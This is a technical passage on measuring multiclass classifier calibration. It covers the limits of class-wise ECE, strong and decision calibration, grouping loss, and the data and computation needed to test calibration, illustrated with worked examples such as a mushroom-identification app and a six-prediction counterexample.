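The class-wise ECE is usually very small when there are many classes. Hegazy and colleagues report a value of 0.000247 for the vision transformer on ImageNet whose weak calibration error was 0.0945, nearly 400 times as large. Gupta and Ramdas found that the class-wise ECE of a ResNet-50 was lower on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 (0.0022) than on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 (0.0046), even though its top-label error was higher (0.118 compared with 0.025).

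The class-wise ECE is at most $2/K$ for $K$ classes, so its upper bound falls as the number of classes grows. The gap between a frequency and a prediction is never more than their sum, so the error for one class is at most its base rate plus its average predicted probability. Base rates add up to 1 over all the classes, and so do the average predictions. The errors of all the classes therefore add up to at most 2, and their average, which is the class-wise ECE, is at most $2/K$.

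This ceiling is 0.2 for 10 classes, 0.02 for 100 and 0.002 for 1,000. The ResNet-50 was at about 2 percent of the ceiling on CIFAR-10 and 11 percent on CIFAR-100, a nearly fivefold rise that matches the rise in its top-label error. The transformer was at about 12 percent. Class-wise ECEs therefore can't be compared between problems with different numbers of classes, and a value as small as 0.000247 is not evidence of good calibration.

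A small average can also hide a dangerous error in a single class. Suppose an app identifies 1,000 equally common species of mushroom, and we test it on 100,000 photographs. For 100 of them it gives an edible species a probability of 0.9 and the deadly death cap a probability of 0.1, but 90 of the 100 show death caps and only 10 show the edible species. Suppose these probabilities for the two species occur nowhere else, and every other prediction is perfectly calibrated. The probabilities for both species are off by 0.8 on these photographs, which make up a thousandth of the test set, so the error for each species is 0.0008. The other 998 species have no error, so averaging over all 1,000 gives a class-wise ECE of 0.0000016, about 150 times smaller than the figure for the transformer.

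One remedy is to report the worst class instead of the average. Hegazy and colleagues do this by extending their search for the largest weighted gap to cover every class. For the mushroom app, this gives 0.0008. Reporting the worst class removes the dilution by the other 998 species, but not by the 99,900 other photographs.

Another remedy is to change the weights. Some versions weight each class by its base rate, which makes rare classes count even less. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, suggest that dividing by the base rate would be more natural, although they keep equal weights. Dividing the death cap's error of 0.0008 by its base rate of 0.001 gives 0.8, which is hard to overlook. But dividing by a small base rate also magnifies chance errors, which are largest for rare classes because they have the fewest examples.

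Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, attribute part of the problem to the huge number of near-zero predictions, which "wash out" the score. They suggest excluding predictions below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. This would make the app's error much more visible, since most species have a probability near zero in most photographs. But it would also exclude cases where the classifier mistakenly gives a dangerous species a probability near zero.

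Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, show why such cases matter. If an event has a predicted probability of 0.49 and a frequency of 0.50, the gap is 0.01. If the prediction is 0.0001 and the frequency is 0.01, the gap is slightly smaller, at 0.0099, but the event happens 100 times as often as predicted. Their measure is the percentage of predictions that a statistical test finds incompatible with the observed frequency. It is designed for two classes, so with more classes one can apply it to each class against the rest. It does not shrink merely because a class is rare. However, it depends on the amount of data, and with enough examples the test will reject even harmless deviations.

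When only a few classes are critical, examining each of them separately is simpler. Kull and colleagues recommend drawing a reliability diagram for every class. Nixon and colleagues plotted the calibration errors of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 class by class and found them clearly unequal. In the death cap's diagram, the app's mistake would appear as a point at a predicted probability of 0.1 and an observed frequency of 0.9.

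## Strong calibration: the whole probability vector

The checks for weak, top-label and class-wise calibration all pool inputs with different probability vectors, and errors can cancel within a pool. Strong calibration pools only inputs that received exactly the same vector. If the skin-lesion classifier reports (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for 200 lesions, then 140 of them must be benign, 40 precancerous and 20 malignant. In symbols,

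$$P\bigl(Y = k \,\bigm|\, g(X) = v\bigr) = v_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every reported vector } v.$$

The definition comes from weather forecasting. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), Bröcker extended the rain forecaster's condition to any finite list of outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow and sunshine. Vaicenavicius and colleagues argued in 2019 that developers of safety-critical classifiers should use this condition, because most evaluations covered only confidence. Widmann and colleagues, who chose the name "strong", write that users can "fully trust" the probabilities of a classifier that meets the condition.

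### Six predictions that pass every weaker check

Vaicenavicius and colleagues show how much the weaker notions can miss with a classifier that has three classes and reports six vectors equally often.

| Prediction | True class frequencies | Predicted class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 3 | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 2 | 0.7 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 3 | 0.6 |
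| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | 1 | 0.7 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 1 | 0.5 |

The confidence is 0.6 in every row, so the weak check pools all six rows. Their average accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.5)/6 = 0.6, so the weak calibration error is 0.

The top-label check pools rows with the same predicted class. Predictions of class 1 are right 70 percent of the time in one row and 50 percent in the other, which averages to 60 percent. The same is true of class 2, and predictions of class 3 are right 60 percent of the time in both rows. The top-label error is therefore also 0.

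For class-wise calibration, each class receives each of the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in two rows. The observed frequencies are as follows.

| | Where the prediction is 0.1 | Where it is 0.3 | Where it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (0.2 + 0.0)/2 = 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 | (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 |
| Class 2 | (0.2 + 0.0)/2 = 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 | (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 |
| Class 3 | (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1 | (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3 | (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 |

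Every frequency matches its prediction, so the class-wise error is 0 too. Checking sums of probabilities would not reveal the miscalibration either, because with only three classes, class-wise calibration implies calibration for every set of classes.

Yet every row is wrong. A common measure of the distance between a predicted vector $v$ and the true frequencies $r$ is the total variation distance,

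$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |v_k - r_k|.$$

The sum is halved because it counts misplaced probability twice, once in the class that gets too much and once in the class that gets too little. In the first row the distance is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.1. It is also 0.1 in every other row, since the classifier always moves 0.1 of probability between classes 1 and 2. The ECE for strong calibration is the average of this distance over the predictions, so it is 0.1.

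### What the errors cost a user

Suppose a user can take a bet that pays 1 if class 1 occurs, loses 1 if class 2 occurs, and costs a fee of 0.15 whatever the outcome. The expected gain is the probability of class 1, minus the probability of class 2, minus 0.15. A user who trusts the vectors accepts the bet when the expected gain is positive, which is true for three of the six predictions.

| Prediction | Gain the user expects | Average gain in fact |
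|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.15 = +0.05 | 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.15 = −0.15 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.15 = +0.35 | 0.7 − 0.0 − 0.15 = +0.55 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.15 = +0.15 | 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.15 = −0.05 |

Two of the three bets lose money on average. If each of the six predictions occurs once, the user expects to gain 0.55 in total but gains only 0.35. The user would have gained 0.55 by accepting the bet only at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3).

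This user can misjudge the expected payoff even when the classifier is class-wise calibrated, because the bet depends on the difference between two probabilities. Whenever the probability of class 1 is too high by 0.1, that of class 2 is too low by 0.1, so the difference is off by 0.2. This is the largest possible error for a bet with these stakes, because the error in an expected payoff is at most the total variation distance times the range of the payoffs, which is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 here.

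### The guarantee for decisions

Strong calibration rules out such losses for every user, whatever the stakes. To see why, take all the inputs that received a vector $v$, and let $u(a, k)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when class $k$ occurs. The classes occur among these inputs with frequencies $v$, so the average payoff of the action is

$$\sum_k v_k\, u(a, k).$$

This is exactly what a user would calculate from the prediction, so the action that looks best is the best one for these inputs. Since the same holds for every other vector, a user who sees only the prediction cannot do better than to act as if it were true. Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*, call such forecasts a "transparent interface" between prediction and decision. They add that the case for calibration is stronger when forecasts cover many possible outcomes,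 although calibration is also hardest to achieve then.

The argument holds for any payoffs, so the developer of a classifier does not need to know them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a company that supplies one skin-disease model to many healthcare providers, each with its own treatments and costs. As in their result on weak calibration, users can do no better with a rule designed for different stakes, and they can correctly calculate their average loss in advance. Calculating it in advance matters because a hospital may never learn what happened to all of its patients. The six-prediction classifier provides neither guarantee. The bettor expects 0.55 but gets 0.35, and would do better by pretending that the fee was 0.40 and so accepting only at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3).

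Conversely, if the classifier is not strongly calibrated, someone can exploit a user who trusts it. If the class frequencies among cases where the classifier reports some vector $v$ differ from $v$, at least one class occurs less often than predicted, because both lists sum to 1. Someone can then offer the user a ticket that pays 1 if that class occurs, at a price between its true frequency and its predicted probability. The user expects to profit from the ticket but loses money on average whenever the classifier reports $v$. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this equivalence. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) credits Foster and Vohra with an older version, in which predictions are calibrated exactly when no user, in any decision problem, could have gained by consistently swapping some of their actions for others.

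In the same framework, weak calibration covers only the choice between reporting the predicted class and answering "I don't know". Class-wise calibration covers decisions about one class at a time, where false alarms and missed cases may have different losses. Neither notion covers the bet, because it compares two classes.

Most users choose among a few actions, so they may not need a guarantee that covers every possible decision. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose decision calibration, which requires the calculated and actual losses to agree only for decisions with at most a fixed number of actions. The bet has two actions, accept and decline, so the six-prediction classifier fails decision calibration even when the limit is two, the smallest number that leaves a choice. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) supports the proposal. It finds that decision calibration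 gives cautious users, who prepare for the worst case that the guarantee allows, the same reason to trust the forecasts as full calibration does.

However, the guarantee holds only on average, as *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) stresses, so any single case may still turn out badly. It also assumes that the stakes are the same for all inputs with the same prediction. If surgery is more dangerous for older patients, for example, a doctor needs to know how often the disease occurs among older patients who received a given vector, which may differ from its frequency among all patients who received it.

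### Lenses: partial views of strong calibration

Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe the weaker notions as views of strong calibration through different "lenses". A lens is a rule that replaces the original outcome with a simpler one that may depend on the prediction, such as whether the predicted class was right. The original vector determines a probability for each new outcome, so the lens creates a new classification problem with its own predictions, which may or may not be calibrated.

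| New outcome | What (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes | Notion it checks |
|---|---|---|
| The class itself | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Strong calibration |
| Was the predicted class right? | yes 0.6, no 0.4 | Weak calibration |
| Which class was predicted, and was it right? | class 1: yes 0.6, no 0.4 | Top-label calibration |
| Is it class 2? | yes 0.3, no 0.7 | Class-wise calibration, for class 2 |
| Is it class 1 or class 3? | yes 0.7, no 0.3 | Calibration for one set of classes |
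| Was it the likeliest class, the second likeliest or another? | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Calibration of the two largest entries |

A strongly calibrated classifier is calibrated under every lens. Among inputs that receive the prediction $v$, the classes occur with frequencies $v$, so any outcome defined from those classes occurs as often as $v$ implies. Pooling vectors that imply the same probabilities for that outcome does not change this. A classifier that is calibrated under a particular lens may not be strongly calibrated, because the lens can pool vectors whose opposite errors cancel.

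This happens even with the last lens in the table, which keeps all three numbers in the vector and discards only which class each belongs to. The six vectors of Vaicenavicius and colleagues contain the same three numbers in different orders, so this lens pools them all. Among them, the class ranked most likely occurs 60 percent of the time, the second 30 percent and the third 10 percent, as predicted.

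A lens is still useful when it matches what the user needs to know, particularly if there are too many classes to check the whole vector with the available data. Hegazy and colleagues take a related approach called utility calibration. They group inputs by the payoff the user expects and compare it with the payoff the user receives, again looking for the range with the largest weighted gap. In the betting example, the user overestimates the gain by 0.2 at both +0.05 and +0.15. Each of these predictions makes up a sixth of the total, so the largest weighted gap is (0.2 + 0.2)/6, or about 0.067. This check finds an error that the weak, top-label and class-wise checks all miss. But it requires knowing the user's stakes, or at least a set of stakes that users might have. It also aims only to make the expected payoff reliable, not to ensure that the user makes the best decision.

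### What implies what

Resin and colleagues worked out which notions of calibration imply which others, and used counterexamples to show that no other implications hold among the notions they studied. The table below covers the notions defined so far, including subset calibration, which concerns the summed probability of every set of classes. A "yes" means that any classifier with the property on the left also has the property at the top. Each "no" comes with an example that has the property on the left but not the one at the top.

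| | Strong | Subset | Class-wise | Top-label | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Subset** | no: six predictions | – | yes | no: 40 instances | no: 40 instances |
| **Class-wise** | no: six predictions | no: cat or dog | – | no: 40 instances | no: 40 instances |
| **Top-label** | no: six predictions | no: road scene | no: road scene | – | yes |
| **Weak** | no: six predictions | no: road scene | no: road scene | no: two patients | – |

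In the road scene, the classifier swaps the probabilities of a person and an animal. The six predictions have all four of the weaker properties, so a classifier can have them all without being strongly calibrated. With only two classes, the first four notions are equivalent, but weak calibration is still weaker, as the spam filter with two cancelling errors showed.

Authors often rank these notions of calibration in a single order. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, for example, places weak calibration below class-wise calibration and class-wise below strong. This order is a fair guide to how difficult each one is to achieve, but the 40-instance example from Silva Filho and colleagues contradicts the placement of weak below class-wise.

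Resin and colleagues add a condition they call modal calibration, which requires that among inputs with the same predicted class, that class is the most common one. Only strong calibration ensures this. Suppose a classifier reports (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for every input, while the classes occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. It predicts class 1 with a confidence of 0.4 and is right 40 percent of the time, so it has both weak and top-label calibration. But it lacks modal calibration because class 2 is more common, and always predicting class 2 would be right half the time.

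### Same prediction, different true probabilities

Strong calibration is the most one can require by comparing predictions with outcomes alone, but a strongly calibrated classifier can still predict the wrong probabilities for individual inputs. Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for matching the true probabilities.

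*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates the difference with a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6. Sixty percent of them have cancer, but the group could consist of two equal-sized subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20 percent do, since (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. The prediction would then match the group's average but be wrong for everyone in it. This can happen even when accuracy is the best possible. The paper constructs a calibrated two-class classifier that always predicts the likelier class but gives the wrong probability for every input.

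The grouping loss measures this variation. Let $S$ be the reported vector, $C$ the class frequencies among inputs that received it, $Q$ the true probabilities given everything in the input, and $Y$ the outcome, written as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. The Brier score then splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{E\|S - Y\|^2}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{E\|S - C\|^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E\|C - Q\|^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E\|Q - Y\|^2}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

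The last two parts add up to the refinement loss. In the clinic example, the model that reports (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for every lesion has a calibration loss of 0 and a refinement loss of 0.46. Suppose width is the only useful information in the photographs, and the true probabilities are (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) for narrow lesions and (0.5, 0.32, 0.18) for wide ones. Both vectors differ from the prediction by 0.2, 0.12 and 0.08, so the grouping loss is 0.04 + 0.0144 + 0.0064, or about 0.06. The remaining 0.40 is irreducible because lesions of the same width can belong to different classes.

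Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, describe the grouping loss as the information about the outcome that is lost when a classifier reduces an input to a prediction. The loss is zero only if the prediction retains everything in the input that bears on the class. Recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities, cannot restore the lost information because it uses only the prediction and must treat inputs with the same prediction alike. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), which applies the idea to the confidence of language models, notes that recalibration can even increase the loss if it gives the same new value to answers that had different scores.

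The true probabilities are usually unknown, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues showed how to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take inputs with similar confidence, divide them into regions according to the network's internal representation, and compare the accuracy in each region. For instance, if inputs with a confidence of 0.7 fall into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, there must be some grouping loss. The actual loss could be larger than this estimate, since the true probabilities may also vary within each region.

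They applied the method to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. On 30,000 unusual images, such as paintings, toys and origami, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. One of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, looked well calibrated after recalibration but was strongly overconfident for some kinds of image and underconfident for others. They detected little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They saw the same pattern in a language model that sorted questions by topic, detecting grouping loss for five topics that were missing from its training but not for the five it had been trained on. The image results concern only confidence, because there were too few images per class for finer checks, so a user who saw the whole probability vector might be able to see some of the variation.

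The decision guarantee covers only users who see nothing but the prediction, so grouping loss does not contradict it. A doctor who can also examine the patient may do better. Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the chance of cancer exceeds 50 percent. A doctor who relies on the prediction of 0.6 treats both subgroups, including the one with a 20 percent risk. If the threshold were 10 percent, treating both subgroups would be right despite their different risks. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows more generally that grouping loss is most likely to cause bad decisions when the calibrated probability is close to the threshold for action.

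The subgroups may also be defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex. A classifier can be strongly calibrated for the whole population and still fail group-wise calibration if women and men who receive the same prediction have the disease at different rates.

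## How strong calibration is tested, and how much data it takes

A direct test of strong calibration requires the classifier to predict the same probability vectors repeatedly, which happens less often as the number of classes grows.

### Counting the possible predictions

Suppose a classifier rounds its probabilities to tenths. Each prediction then divides ten tenths among $K$ classes, and there are $\binom{K+9}{10}$ ways to do so.

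| Classes | Possible predictions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10¹³ |

Collecting 100 labelled examples of every vector would take 1,100 examples for two classes, 6,600 for three and more than nine million for ten. Real classifiers output some vectors far more often than others, so a few common ones may be easy to check. The rest are rare and include most of the predictions in which the classifier is unsure.

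Tenths are also too coarse when there are many classes. If a classifier gives each of 100 classes a probability of 0.01, the nearest vector in tenths gives 0.1 to ten classes and 0 to the other 90, so rounding misplaces 90 percent of the probability. Rounding to hundredths avoids this but allows about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ vectors. The number of possible vectors grows only as a power of $K$ when the step is fixed (roughly the tenth power, for tenths), but exponentially when the step has to shrink as $K$ rises.

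### A lower limit on the data

Counting does not settle the matter, because a clever test might not need to see every vector many times. Gopalan and colleagues proved that no test can escape the problem in the worst case. They define a classifier's distance from strong calibration as the smallest average change to its predictions that would make them strongly calibrated, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the entries. A test must accept every strongly calibrated classifier with probability at least 2/3, and reject every classifier at a distance of $\alpha$ or more with probability at least 2/3. When $K$ is large enough, any such test needs at least

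$$n \ge \left(\frac{c}{\alpha}\right)^{(K-1)/2}$$

labelled examples, where $c$ is a fixed positive constant. For small $\alpha$, every two extra classes multiply the requirement by $c/\alpha$. The test does not even have to measure the error, only to tell a perfect classifier from a bad one.

The proof compares two classifiers that report the same large collection of vectors, all equally often. The vectors are well separated from one another, and none gives any class a probability close to 1. The first classifier is strongly calibrated because each time it reports a vector $v$, the true class is drawn at random with probabilities $v$. For the second, called the frozen classifier, the true class is drawn this way only the first time $v$ appears, and it stays the same every time $v$ appears again. The frozen classifier is badly miscalibrated, because the true class is always the same when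 it reports a vector such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

Until some vector appears twice, the two classifiers produce data with the same probabilities, so no test can tell them apart. With $N$ equally common vectors, the first repeat takes about $\sqrt{N}$ examples, and $N$ grows exponentially with the number of classes. This is the birthday paradox, by which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. The vectors must also be far apart, because otherwise a small change could merge many of them into one calibrated prediction, and the frozen classifier would not be far from calibration.

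With ten classes and probabilities in tenths, there are 92,378 possible vectors. If all are equally common, about 360 examples give an even chance that some vector repeats. A test set of 10,000 would contain about 540 pairs of examples with the same vector. The two examples in a pair would always have the same class for the frozen classifier, but only about a quarter of the time for the calibrated one, so the two classifiers are easy to tell apart. With 100 classes, the same chance of a repeat takes about 7.7 million examples.

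The theorem concerns the worst case, and some classifiers are much easier to test. The clinic's base-rate model, for example, reports a single vector, so a few hundred lesions would be enough to check it. The theorem also leaves the constant $c$ and the point at which $K$ becomes "large enough" unspecified, so it cannot be used to calculate how much data a particular number of classes requires. It does show that any method that works with little data for every classifier must measure something weaker than the distance from strong calibration.

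### A test without bins

Widmann and colleagues point out that the usual binned estimate of the strong calibration error is biased and often fails to approach the true value even as the amount of data grows. They proposed comparing examples in pairs instead.

An example's residual is the outcome minus the prediction. If the skin-lesion classifier reports (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the lesion is benign, the residual is (1, 0, 0) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). Multiplying two examples' residuals entry by entry and adding the products gives a positive number if the errors point in similar directions. For two lesions with this prediction, the result is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 if both are benign and −0.26 if one is benign and the other malignant. If the classes occur with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average over all pairs is 0.

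The kernel calibration error extends this to pairs with different predictions, and gives more weight to pairs whose predictions are similar. A function called a kernel, $\kappa$, sets the weight. If $e_Y$ is the outcome written as a vector and $(X', Y')$ is a second example drawn independently, the error is

$$\text{KCE} = \sqrt{E\Bigl[\kappa\bigl(g(X), g(X')\bigr)\,\bigl(e_Y - g(X)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(e_{Y'} - g(X')\bigr)\Bigr]}.$$

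Widmann and colleagues allow more general kernels, but they used this form in their experiments, with $\kappa(v, v') = \exp(-d(v, v')/\nu)$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two predictions. The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $d$ grows. They prove that for a broad class of kernels, including this type, the error is zero if and only if the classifier is strongly calibrated.

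The six-prediction classifier of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, which passes the weak, top-label and class-wise checks, shows how this works. Each of its vectors has neighbours at distances 0.2 and 0.3 with the opposite error, and three vectors at distance 0.5, two with the same error and one with the opposite. Adding up the weighted products gives

$$\text{KCE}^2 = \frac{0.02}{6}\,\bigl(1 - e^{-0.2/\nu}\bigr)\bigl(1 - e^{-0.3/\nu}\bigr),$$

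which is positive for every bandwidth. The opposite errors cannot cancel completely, because the kernel gives them less weight than it gives to pairs with identical predictions.

The size of the result means little by itself, because it also depends on $\nu$. The same classifier gives about 0.0005 for $\nu = 0.5$ and 0.0027 for $\nu = 0.1$.

### From an error to a p-value

We estimate the squared error from $n$ examples by averaging the weighted product over every pair. This estimate is unbiased, so for a calibrated classifier it scatters around zero and is sometimes negative. A binned ECE can never be negative, so chance gaps always push it above zero. A faster version of the kernel estimate uses only separate pairs (the first example with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on). It is also unbiased but much noisier, because with 250 examples it averages only 125 pairs instead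 of 31,125.

The raw estimate has no natural scale, so Widmann and colleagues turn it into a test. The p-value is the probability that a strongly calibrated classifier would produce an estimate at least as large as the one observed. For their kernel, the probability that an unbiased estimate for such a classifier reaches $t$ is at most $\exp(-\lfloor n/2 \rfloor t^2/8)$, where $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ is the number of separate pairs. This bound holds whatever the classifier and the amount of data, but it is very loose. With 250 examples, it falls below 5 percent only when the estimate exceeds about 0.44, hundreds of times the value for the six-prediction classifier. The alternative is to approximate how the estimate would vary for a calibrated classifier with a large data set, which gives a much more sensitive test but no guarantee for small samples.

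One experiment compared the tests on artificial data with ten classes, using 10,000 sets of 250 predictions from each of three sources. In the first source, the classes followed the predicted probabilities. In the second, half the outcomes followed the predictions and the other half were always class 1. In the third, every class was equally likely, whatever the prediction. The sharper kernel tests rejected the calibrated source at about the intended false rejection rate, and the version that uses all pairs was good at detecting miscalibration in the other two. An older test based on the binned ECE rejected the calibrated source too often. The binned estimate also became less reliable with more classes, and was high even for calibrated predictions.

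These results show little about how well the test detects subtle errors. The formulas in the paper's appendix give a strong ECE of 0.45 for the second source and about 0.71 for the third, compared with 0.1 for the six-prediction classifier. A test that detects such large errors with 250 examples might still miss errors of ordinary size.

Widmann and colleagues also tested pretrained networks on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Different estimators of calibration error ranked the networks in different orders. The test that uses all pairs of photographs rejected strong calibration for every network, with p-values of essentially zero. The faster version, which used 5,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs, gave p-values between about 0.18 and 0.91 and did not reject it for any network, so a high p-value may reflect a test with little power rather than a well-calibrated classifier. A low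 p-value shows that the classifier is not perfectly calibrated, but not that the error is large enough to matter.

Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, use a kernel differently, to estimate the size of the error. They estimate the class frequencies at each prediction by averaging the outcomes of the other examples, giving more weight to those with similar predictions. Comparing these frequencies with the prediction gives, for instance, the calibration loss in the Brier score. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows, but acknowledge that strong calibration becomes substantially harder to estimate with more classes. Bins become infeasible, and their own method depends on how well the kernel works on long vectors.

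### Why kernels do not overturn the lower limit

The bound on the kernel test's p-value does not contain the number of classes. This does not contradict the theorem of Gopalan and colleagues, because a classifier can be far from strong calibration and still have a tiny kernel calibration error.

The frozen classifier has ten classes and 92,378 equally common vectors. A vector $v$ that always precedes class $y$ has a total variation error of $1 - v_y$, which averages about 0.74, so the strong ECE is about 0.74. The kernel error is much smaller. The classes for different vectors were fixed independently at random, so the products of their residuals average out to about zero. Only pairs of examples with the same vector contribute, and they make up one pair in 92,378. The expected squared kernel error is therefore about 0.74/92,378, or 0.000008. This is less than a fiftieth of the value for the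 six-prediction classifier with a bandwidth of 0.5, although the frozen classifier's strong ECE is more than seven times as large.

The kernel test needs enough data to distinguish this small number from zero. With more classes, the number shrinks exponentially while the strong ECE stays large. The test avoids bins and, with enough data, detects any departure from strong calibration. It needs less data when errors are similar for neighbouring predictions, as when a network is overconfident about every image of one kind. Errors that change direction from each predicted vector to the next are as hard to detect as the theorem implies.

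### Decision calibration: enough data, too much computation

The other way forward is to ask for less than strong calibration. Zhao and colleagues' decision calibration does so by limiting the number of actions that a user can choose between. For two actions, the user's rule is always a comparison of the form $a \cdot v > b$, which divides the possible predictions with a flat boundary. In the earlier bet on class 1 against class 2, the user accepts if $v_1 - v_2 > 0.15$. Gopalan and colleagues write the error for two actions as

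$$\max_{a,\,b}\; \Bigl\|E\bigl[(e_Y - v)\,\mathbb{1}(a\cdot v > b)\bigr]\Bigr\| + \Bigl\|E\bigl[(e_Y - v)\,\mathbb{1}(a\cdot v \le b)\bigr]\Bigr\|,$$

where $v$ is the prediction and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula compares the average prediction with the average outcome on each side of the boundary and finds the boundary with the largest total gap. For the six-prediction classifier, the boundary set by the bet gives 0.024 on each side, so the decision calibration error is at least 0.047.

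Zhao and colleagues proved that a number of examples polynomial in $K$ is enough. Each check pools all the predictions on one side of a boundary, so no particular vector has to recur. A flat boundary also has only about $K$ parameters, which limits how closely it can fit chance patterns in the data.

Finding the worst boundary is the hard part. Gopalan and colleagues show that it is as hard as a well-known learning problem, finding a linear rule that agrees with yes-or-no labels more often than chance when no linear rule fits them perfectly. They conclude that, under a standard but unproven assumption, no algorithm can find the worst boundary in time polynomial in $K$, even for two actions. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can distinguish a long random list of conditions from one in which nearly all the conditions can be met together. Each condition requires either an odd or an even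 number of certain variables to be true.

Zhao and colleagues described their method as efficient in both time and data, but Gopalan and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues' theorem covers only data. The method replaces the sharp boundary with a gradual one and improves it step by step. It isn't guaranteed to find the worst boundary, so a search that finds no bad boundary does not prove that none exists. The method may still work well in practice, since a problem that is hard in the worst case is not necessarily hard for typical networks.

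Decision calibration also gives up protection for users with more actions than the limit. The frozen classifier nearly passes the test for two actions, because any boundary that leaves many vectors on one side pools thousands of unrelated errors, which mostly cancel. A user with two actions would get roughly the payoff they expected, but one who could respond to each vector separately would find the predictions badly wrong.

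### Projected smooth calibration

Gopalan and colleagues trace the hardness to the sharp threshold, which treats predictions just above and just below it completely differently. Their alternative, projected smooth calibration, replaces the threshold with a gradual slope. For each class $i$, take a weighted sum $a_i \cdot v$ of the predicted probabilities, with weights between −1 and 1, and apply a function $\phi_i$ with values between −1 and 1 that never changes faster than its input. The error is the largest value of

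$$\left|E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K} (e_{Y,i} - v_i)\,\phi_i(a_i \cdot v)\right]\right|$$

over all choices of the weights and functions.

With weights of 1 for the classes in a set and 0 for the others, the weighted sum is the set's total probability. A small error therefore guarantees that for every set of classes, including sets not chosen in advance, the summed probabilities are close to those of some perfectly calibrated yes-or-no predictor for that set. Class-wise calibration does not guarantee this, as the cat-or-dog example showed.

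The weights can be negative, so the definition covers more than sets of classes. The six-prediction classifier is calibrated for every set of classes, but its projected smooth calibration error is at least 0.027. The weights (1, −1, 0), which compare class 1 with class 2 as the bet does, give this bound.

A polynomial whose degree is proportional to $1/\alpha$ can approximate any gradual slope to within $\alpha$, and a kernel made of powers of $v \cdot v'$ lets an algorithm search all such polynomials without listing them. Much like the kernel calibration error, the algorithm weights residuals by the similarity of predictions. It detects an error larger than $\alpha$ with data and running time of $K^{O(1/\alpha)}$, where the exponent is at most some constant times $1/\alpha$. This is polynomial in the number of classes for any fixed $\alpha$, but the power can be high. If the exponent were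 exactly $1/\alpha$, detecting an error of 0.1 with 100 classes would take 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, steps. A user who cares only about sets of at most five classes can replace the base of 100 with 5, apart from factors polynomial in $K$, and 5¹⁰ is about ten million.

Gopalan and colleagues show, under a similar assumption about lists of parity conditions, that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both $K$ and $1/\alpha$. They also describe a faster version that allows only S-shaped slopes, but it does not keep the guarantee for sets.

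Projected smooth calibration does not guarantee consistency between sets. For each set, there is a calibrated predictor close to the classifier's sums, but the predictors for different sets may contradict one another, so there may be no single strongly calibrated classifier nearby. Checking for one would again require an exponential amount of data. So would letting the slope depend on the whole vector in any gradual way, rather than on a weighted sum. The definition is therefore close to the limit of what a test can cover with a manageable amount of data.

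### Giving less weight to rare predictions

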